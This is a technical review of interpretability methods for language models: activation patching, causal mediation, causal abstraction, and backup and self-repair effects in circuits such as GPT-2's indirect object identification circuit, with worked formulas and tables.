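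ROME finds its new value by gradient descent, which searches for any output at the chosen layer that makes the model predict "Paris", whether or not that layer normally supplies the city. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates a related problem in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose between two names. Patching one optimised direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. The single-direction patch had activated a route through the MLP that the model hardly uses on normal inputs.

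Edits can also affect facts they weren't meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on made-up facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and the model's internal representations took on the ring shape. Editing a single fact with ROME distorted this structure and made the model worse at recalling and reasoning about other entities. The damage was greater when the new answer was further from the old one on the ring. The team found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models, for instance in how they represent the days of the week. A correct new answer therefore isn't enough to show that an edit found and replaced one isolated memory. Facts could still be stored locally, since damage to one shared component could affect many of them.

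Evidence that a fact is stored at the traced layer would have to include comparisons with other locations. It would support the claim if the best possible edit worked at that layer and failed elsewhere, but in the experiments on GPT-J, edits succeeded at almost every layer.

### Other models and architectures

The claim about carrying information has held up better, though its details vary between models. Meng and colleagues found the early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the parts of a name more quickly.

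In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar effect in early MLP layers, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models early attention had a larger effect. The number of layers doesn't explain this, because their main LLaMA example has 16 layers and their Qwen example has 28. The DeepSeek example is a Qwen model trained further on DeepSeek's outputs, so it isn't independent evidence of a second exception.

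When Choe and colleagues froze attention at its corrupted values in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the restored states lost little of their effect. They argue that freezing didn't suppress attention enough, and they found support for attention's role when they set its output to zero in five consecutive layers. Alternatively, the two original tests may measure different things. Restoring an attention output tests whether that output is enough to bring back some of the answer, while freezing attention tests whether a restored state still needs it. A state restored after the important attention layers already contains their output.

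The evidence on Qwen also varies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that early MLP layers were the main site in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a smaller contribution from early attention. *Moir* (2026), which examines only MLP layers, reports a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a layer number from one version of a model applies to another, even within the same family.

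Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, using text on both sides. Unlike GPT-2, these models can therefore use words that come after the subject when processing the last subject token. The early MLP site appeared in these models too, but its effect was weaker and more spread out, even for facts on which the two kinds of model were equally confident. The best range of layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced site, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly.

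Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, has no separate attention and MLP layers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in it, replacing the subject with another one instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about Jordan's sport. They again found an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. But no component had a strong effect only at the early site, whereas MLP layers in a comparable transformer do, so tracing didn't identify one matrix to edit. ROME worked on any of three matrices, across a range of early and middle layers.

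## Which of the original assumptions does a neural network remove, and which remain?

Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland objected to measuring natural effects in people because researchers would have to test the same people twice. A language model starts every run from the same weights and keeps nothing from the run before, so researchers can test the same prompt as often as they like, with and without an edit.

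In a drug trial, researchers can observe only one potential outcome for each patient, which the statistician Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues say the one major advantage of their method over such a trial is that it avoids this problem, because they can "manufacture outputs from the model under any conceivable interventions". This is true of the outputs, but conclusions about the model drawn from them still depend on assumptions.

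### Replacing assumptions with extra runs

For patients, estimating the average of Y(0, M(1)) takes the mediation formula and all the assumptions behind it. For prompts, it takes only arithmetic. Let xᵢ be a reference prompt and xᵢ′ its edited version. Write M(x) for the value the mediator takes on prompt x, and f(x, m) for the outcome on prompt x when the researcher sets the mediator to m. Over n pairs of prompts,

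average of Y(0, M(1)) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ, M(xᵢ′))

Each term is the result of one patched run, and the researcher never has to assume that two quantities are independent. The three hypothetical populations gave the same results in every trial, but if the patients were prompts, the researcher could tell the populations apart by checking which prompts had both M(1) = 1 and Y(0, 1) = 1.

| Assumption about patients | What replaces it for prompts |
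|---|---|
| Consistency | The edit and the inserted value are exact, and one prompt's run doesn't affect another's |
| Positivity | The researcher runs every prompt under both conditions and can set the mediator to any value |
| No confounding of the treatment | Each prompt serves as its own comparison |
| No confounding of mediator and outcome | The researcher sets the mediator instead of observing it |
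| Cross-world independence | The researcher computes both values for the same prompt |

The last row matters most, because a transformer has many treatment-affected confounders, which are what usually make cross-world independence fail in patients. If the mediator is a head in layer 8, the heads in layers 1 to 7 influence both that head and the output, and editing the prompt changes what they compute. An epidemiologist would see only one of the two values of such a confounder for each patient, but a researcher can observe both in a network. When the researcher patches the head's reference value into a run on the edited prompt, the earlier heads keep their edited-prompt values on every path that bypasses the patched head, and the inserted value was computed from their reference values. The patched run therefore gives Y(1, M(0)) exactly.

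A forward pass also needs none of the error terms in Pearl's causal models, since the tokens and weights determine every activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, leave probability out of their causal models of networks for this reason. They point out that researchers can precisely measure and manipulate every variable in a network, unlike in brains, economies or the weather. Generating text usually involves random sampling, but outcomes such as the logit difference are computed before that step. Measuring and manipulating the variables requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't do it when the developer provides only text output.

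Researchers can test some assumptions that epidemiologists have to take for granted. One is composition, the condition that setting a mediator to the value it already has changes nothing. If patching an attention head with its own output from the same run changes the logit difference, the code has a bug. A separate problem is that even an exact intervention can put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

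### What the prompts stand for

Random assignment keeps differences between patients from biasing a trial. A prompt pair has no such differences, but the edit between the prompts can cause a similar problem by changing two variables at once. Suppose a researcher studies how a model processes sentiment by comparing glowing film reviews with hostile restaurant reviews. The total effect is exact, but it is the effect of changing sentiment and topic together, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position* that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Replacing "nurse" with "man" has the same flaw, since it removes the occupation as well as changing the gender.

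Vig and colleagues also assembled their own population of prompts, whereas patients exist before anyone plans a trial. Their profession prompts all come from a few templates, and they kept only professions that GPT-2 represents as a single token, partly to focus on common ones. The average effect is exact for those prompts, but extending it to GPT-2's treatment of gender in general means assuming that the effect is similar for rarer professions and other phrasings.

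This is an ordinary sampling problem, and access to the network's internals doesn't solve it. Similarly, Meng and colleagues traced only facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, so their averages don't describe what happens when the model gets a fact wrong. Mueller and colleagues list *generality*, the range of data an explanation covers, as one mark of a good mediator. They note that researchers seldom measure it because doing so requires examples from outside the original distribution, which researchers may have to build by hand.

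### Choosing the mediator

Aspirin is an obvious variable to single out in Pearl's example, but in a network the researcher decides which numbers to treat as one variable. The indirect effect is equally exact for a neuron, a head, or an arbitrary collection of half a head and six neurons from another layer, so the researcher can't tell from the calculation that a mediator is a poor choice.

Mueller and colleagues say in their survey that finding influential components isn't enough for mechanistic understanding. Their example is a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on a representation of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If every toxic prompt in the experiment mentions such a group, a component that detects toxicity and one that detects the group could have the same indirect effect,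 even though they would behave differently on a harmless question about the group.

Besides generality, sparsity and selectivity, they want a mediator to be *faithful*, meaning that the explanation built on it matches what the original model does. These criteria conflict. Taking the whole network as a single mediator would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing, so they recommend looking for the best trade-off. They also observe that researchers rarely measure selectivity because they assume it follows from faithfulness and sparsity. They add that this assumption needs checking.

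The best choice of mediator also depends on the purpose. Explaining a behaviour requires variables that people can understand, whereas editing a model only requires that the edit works and has few side effects. A whole layer might therefore be a reasonable choice for editing, even though it would be useless to someone looking for an algorithm.

Researchers can also have a program find the variables. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list of *features*, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. Joshi and colleagues warn that many lists can reconstruct the activations about equally well. A low reconstruction error therefore isn't evidence that the features are the variables the model computes with.

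Some researchers conclude that the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective. On this view, causal inference can't begin until someone has defined the variables, and its formulas can't show that the definitions are good. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a related argument in 2016, that whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until one specifies how people's weight would change, since surgery, exercise and illness would affect mortality differently. Similarly, "this head makes the model truthful" is vague until someone specifies what counts as a truthful answer. Supporters of this view want researchers to define each variable in ordinary language, have people check samples against the definition, and publish the labelling procedure along with the code.

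The recommendation is sensible, but "irreducibly" is too strong. Someone has to propose the label "toxicity", since it can't be derived from a theorem, but its predictions can then be tested and found wrong on new prompts, including harmless ones that mention demographic groups. The size of the component's effect on a given set of prompts doesn't depend on the label.

### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

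Geiger and colleagues have a different account of what justifies a claim about mechanism. They note that, in one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But we lack a simpler description that people can follow. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when one causal model accurately simplifies a more detailed one.

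One of their examples is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, stores the two results as intermediate variables, and checks whether they agree. To claim that a network implements this algorithm, a researcher has to say which neurons correspond to each variable, then test the claim with *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input, replaces the chosen neurons' values with their values from a *source* input, makes the matching replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same answer.

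| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base, with the second variable from the source | Yes | Yes | True |

Mediation analysis measures how much the output changes, while causal abstraction tests whether it changes to the value the algorithm predicts. Here, changing the base to the source has a total effect of zero because both answers are False, yet the algorithm predicts that replacing one variable will make the answer True.

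A prediction of no change can also be informative. If the source's second pair is a square and a pentagon, it doesn't match, and neither does the base's, so the answer should stay False even though the shapes are different. In a mediation study, an unchanged answer would count as a zero effect, but here it supports the claim that the neurons represent whether the pair matches rather than which shapes it contains.

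*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, so the two agree on every test. When they trained a network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. An earlier study had found a match by learning a rotation of the hidden vector, so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many neurons rather than to particular neurons.

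Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of this framework, with a simple model containing only an input, a mediator and an output. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect, the simple model needs no direct arrow from input to output. They make a similar point about *ablation*, in which researchers disable a component by replacing its activation with zero, an average or noise. Removing a concept this way can show that the network uses it, but can't show how the network uses it.

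### Many explanations for one network

Even if a proposed algorithm passes every interchange test, another algorithm might too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

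The first approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run with the rest of the network removed. Each of these circuits was then interpreted by looking for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with how its neurons behaved. This gave about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

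Méloux and colleagues tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Different algorithms can compute the same function through different intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

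The effect of changing a given neuron in this network is identified, because anyone can compute it exactly. These results don't cast doubt on any measured effect, but they do show that the explanation isn't identified, since several incompatible explanations meet the same standard.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so the counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. But the finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly doesn't depend on the counts, and Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

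It is unclear what this implies for language models. Training the small networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger, which would suggest more explanations, but it also has to perform far more tasks, which would suggest fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. The only larger network they tested was trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but couldn't search the rest.

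Another weakness of causal abstraction is that it depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they place no limit on how activations may correspond to the algorithm's variables. Researchers therefore restrict the correspondence, for instance to linear maps, but a perfect accuracy score doesn't test the assumption behind that restriction.

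One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. Replying to a similar pragmatic position, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the intended use. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders; these probes failed when the data changed. This reply seems right for safety decisions, since the cases that matter most are often untested.

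### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's *causal ladder*, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is again refusal. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations supports a claim about association. Patching the layer and observing more refusals supports a claim about intervention for the prompts tested. The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that a user had already used to get round its safeguards.

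Joshi and colleagues class activation patching as interventional evidence and say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Vig and colleagues can compute both outcomes for the same prompt, which is compatible with this view if the two papers concern different variables. A researcher can run the model to find out what it would have output on a prompt with head 5 set to a stated value. But what the model would have done had it recognised the request as harmful depends on which activations amount to recognising harm and what else stays fixed. A patch can show this only if the researcher has chosen the right variable. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

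Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how often papers claim too much. For each claim, they compared the rung of the causal ladder that the method reached with the rung that the wording implied. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, calling a set of heads "the circuit" for a behaviour suggests that it is the only one, which patching doesn't show. The result of this pilot study depends on how the annotators interpreted common verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

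In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose requiring authors who make causal claims to disclose their assumptions, as economists customarily do. Authors would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

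Lin and Liu's evidence that this is needed is an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Only two clearly distinguished the measure from the causal claim, and both were mainly about how such measures fail. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts aren't an estimate of how common the problem is.

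Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details. They report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, although they describe it as their robust finding, because an abstract wouldn't normally show whether the paper has such a section. The coders agreed little better than chance on how far papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a performance measure for a statement of assumptions, depending on the rule used to resolve the coders' disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, but only two of the seven on activation patching.

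The case for disclosing assumptions is stronger than the audit. Lin and Liu point to an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were missing from the smaller one. Earlier papers had relied on the unstated assumption that such features were the model's basic units. Readers could have questioned this sooner if those papers had stated it.

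For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that patching doesn't activate routes the model normally leaves unused, and that the outcome measure reflects the behaviour of interest. Researchers can compute the effect of a patch without these assumptions, but they need them to claim from that effect that a set of components is the mechanism. A useful disclosure would therefore state the computed effect separately from the explanation inferred from it.

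## Does patching one component measure that component's effect alone?

A patched run gives the exact effect of changing one component while the rest of the network processes a particular prompt. Researchers usually want a more general measure, such as how much an attention head contributes to a behaviour. A patched run provides this only if the head's effect would be about the same whatever the other components were doing. The best-studied exception is a task in which several heads can do the same job.

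### A circuit for choosing between names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They call the task *indirect object identification*. The outcome is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

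"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) proposes a *circuit* for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together produce a behaviour. This one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
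| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

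Wang and colleagues tested heads one at a time for a direct influence on the output and found the three name movers. To check for copies they had missed, they then removed all three together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, none repeated. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing "Mary" to the output. They labelled the eight heads with the most influence after the removal as backups, which the one-at-a-time tests had not found.

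A common test of a circuit, *faithfulness*, wouldn't have revealed the omission. It removes everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. The 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference, but a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the two. The results were close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would maximise the difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. So even the 26-head circuit leaves out something the full model can use.

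### How networks compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less after the removal, which offset part of the removal's effect.

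*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same phenomenon for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda compared how much a head's output directly adds to the score of the right next word with how far that score falls when they replace the output. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later computation has made up 0.3. They found this *self-repair* in several model families, though it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

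Some self-repair involves no other head or MLP. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor, S, proportional to the length of the stream's vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

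Suppose, for example, that the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair. A head can therefore look less important than it is even when the network has no backup for it.

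### AND gates, OR gates and broken bottles

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why denoising and noising can disagree. Suppose a component C combines the outputs of A and B, which are both correct on the clean prompt and wrong on the corrupted one.

| Circuit | Denoising A (restoring it in the corrupted run) | Noising A (corrupting it in the clean run) |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | Breaks the behaviour |
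| C needs A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still right |

An AND gate is like the patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin, and an OR gate is like the patient who needs only one of them. The mediated interaction is 1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. A researcher who tests components one at a time will miss the inputs to an AND gate if they use only denoising, and the inputs to an OR gate if they use only noising.

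Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Their example of an OR gate is a pair of redundant heads, such as a name mover and its backup. Real backups compensate only partly, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

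Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these failures to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at the same time, which is called *overdetermination*, a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it, this is called *preemption*. Mueller treats backup heads as preemption and says that removing single components will find the first cause but miss the second. With a perfect backup, the test would miss both, because removing the first cause wouldn't change the outcome. Researchers can find name movers this way because backup heads compensate only partly for their removal.

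Testing every combination of components would solve the problem in principle, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests the more practical approach of testing both the removal and the insertion of each component, and counting it as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Redundancy may therefore lead researchers to underestimate a component's effect more often than to miss it entirely.

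A component can also matter to the computation without changing its result. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking that saved the hiker, but it made no difference to whether the hiker survived. Mueller found something similar in a small model, Pythia 70M. An earlier study had found a component that helps continue numbered lists, but the study's circuit showed no inputs to that component. When Mueller measured effects on this component rather than on the final prediction, the missing inputs appeared, including detectors for particular numbers and for lists of numbers.

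### One head with two effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the two gates with the mediated interaction, a number they can measure for any component. When the clean prompt is the treatment, denoising gives the pure indirect effect, noising gives the total indirect effect, and the interaction is the difference between them. They measured all three for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task. The corrupted prompt in each pair had the same template but different names, with none repeated.

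Their most striking case is L9H9, a name mover. (The label means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294.

Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads at once lowers the logit difference by 3.68. Both prompts end in the same word, and only attention heads can bring information to that position from earlier words, so replacing all their outputs reproduces the corrupted run's prediction. The drop of 3.68 is therefore the total effect of changing the prompt. L9H9 accounts for 70% of this effect by one measure and 8% by the other.

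| Head | Class | Pure effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

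The estimated effect of the name mover head L9H6 changes sign depending on the direction of patching. Restoring the head in the corrupted run favours the right name, but so does corrupting it in the clean run (noising). Someone who used only noising would conclude that the head harms performance.

L5H5 and L8H6 show the reverse pattern, with almost no effect unless the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for heads like L5H5 to detect. The effect is probably also small because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John. These heads help direct the name movers to the right name, but the name movers can't copy a name that isn't in the prompt.

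These are averages, and the effects vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its average.

### Distance and curvature

What determines the size of the interaction? Let δ_M be the change in the mediator's output between the two prompts. Let δ_B be the change in everything that bypasses the mediator and reaches the same point in the residual stream. Write Ψ for the function that turns the stream at that point into the final outcome. If Ψ is smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

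interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The maximum curvature is the largest size (spectral norm) of the second-derivative matrix anywhere in that region. The interaction can't exceed the product of how far the mediator moves, how far its bypass moves, and the maximum curvature of the rest of the network.

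To check the formula with single numbers, suppose Ψ(z) = z², the stream starts at 0, the mediator adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. The outcome is 0 with neither change, 4 with the mediator's change alone, 9 with the bypass's alone, and 25 with both. The interaction is therefore 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The formula gives the same result, since the second derivative of z² is 2 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. If Ψ were a straight line, the interaction would be zero however large the two changes were.

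According to the bound, similar prompts should produce small interactions. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each of the two indirect effects and computed the correlation between the rankings. In one task, *greater-than*, the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

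| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
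| Greater-than, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two results for the name task in GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence, because only the corrupted prompt differs. The figure for gender bias can be consistent with the finding by Vig and colleagues that the two indirect effects were nearly equal. A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, so even tiny interactions can reorder the many heads that barely affect the outcome. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.15 doesn't by itself show that the important heads change rank. Some do in GPT-2 small, at least, where L8H6 is first in one ranking and 133rd in the other.

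Interaction is close to zero in most Tracr models, which are transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every mediator and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model with strong interactions.

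### What each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasise that noising gives the backup heads low ranks. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and these rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect. Three of the four are still in the top 26, though, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads would lose only one of them. The loss of L9H6, one of the three main name movers, is more serious.

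All nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by denoising. By a count from the paper's full table, 19 of the circuit's heads are in the top 26 by noising and 14 are in the top 26 by denoising.

Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, which supports Mueller's advice to test in both directions. The other three have large negative effects, so ranking heads by absolute effect would probably include them. However, the combined list could contain up to 42 heads, and a researcher studying a new task wouldn't know that 26 was the right cutoff. The circuit is also an imperfect standard for judging the lists, given its results on the hardest completeness tests.

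Choosing more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it doesn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even L5H5, which otherwise ranks second. Those heads detect that a name is repeated, and both prompts repeat a name.

### Removing several heads at once

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time but draw conclusions about sets of them. For two components A and B, the effect of corrupting both in the clean run is

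joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

With more components, every pair, triple, and larger group has its own cross-interaction. For 26 heads, that makes about 67 million terms, none of which can be determined from single-head measurements.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this explosion by treating the circuit's 26 heads as one component and the other 118 as another.

| Heads corrupted in the clean run | Fall in logit difference |
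|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The separate effects add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 (allowing for rounding). Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting every head returns the model to its prediction on the corrupted prompt, which contains neither name. Corrupting only the circuit leaves 118 heads working on the original sentence, and without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name, perhaps because "John" appears twice. Those 118 heads help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, which is the only one of their effects that a faithfulness test measures, and hurt by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted.

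A cross-interaction is positive when each component matters more once the other is gone, as with backups, and negative when each matters less, as when one head depends on another's output. These signs are the reverse of those for a single component's mediated interaction, which is positive for an AND gate and negative for an OR gate. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use information from the others.

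If a backup head replaces the name movers, its effect should grow when they are removed. Yet the effect hardly changes for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their influence after the name movers were removed, so these three may have been copying names beforehand too. Other backups do respond. The effect of L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

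One of the negative name movers, L10H7, also becomes helpful when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda mention earlier work that traces part of the backup behaviour to *copy suppression*, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers already predict. Removing the name movers would give such a head less to suppress, so some of the apparent compensation may be reduced suppression.

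Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found redundancy in the greater-than task, where nobody had previously tested components in combination. Removing one early MLP layer lowered their outcome measure by 0.374 and removing the next lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. The separate effects add up to 0.891, about a fifth less than the joint effect.

### Swapping the labels

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and they say that noising adds an interaction to it. Their description depends on calling the clean prompt the treatment, and with that choice it suggests that denoising measures the component's effect alone. If the corrupted prompt is the treatment instead, the same runs of L9H9 give the following results.

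| Quantity | Clean prompt as treatment | Corrupted prompt as treatment |
|---|---|---|
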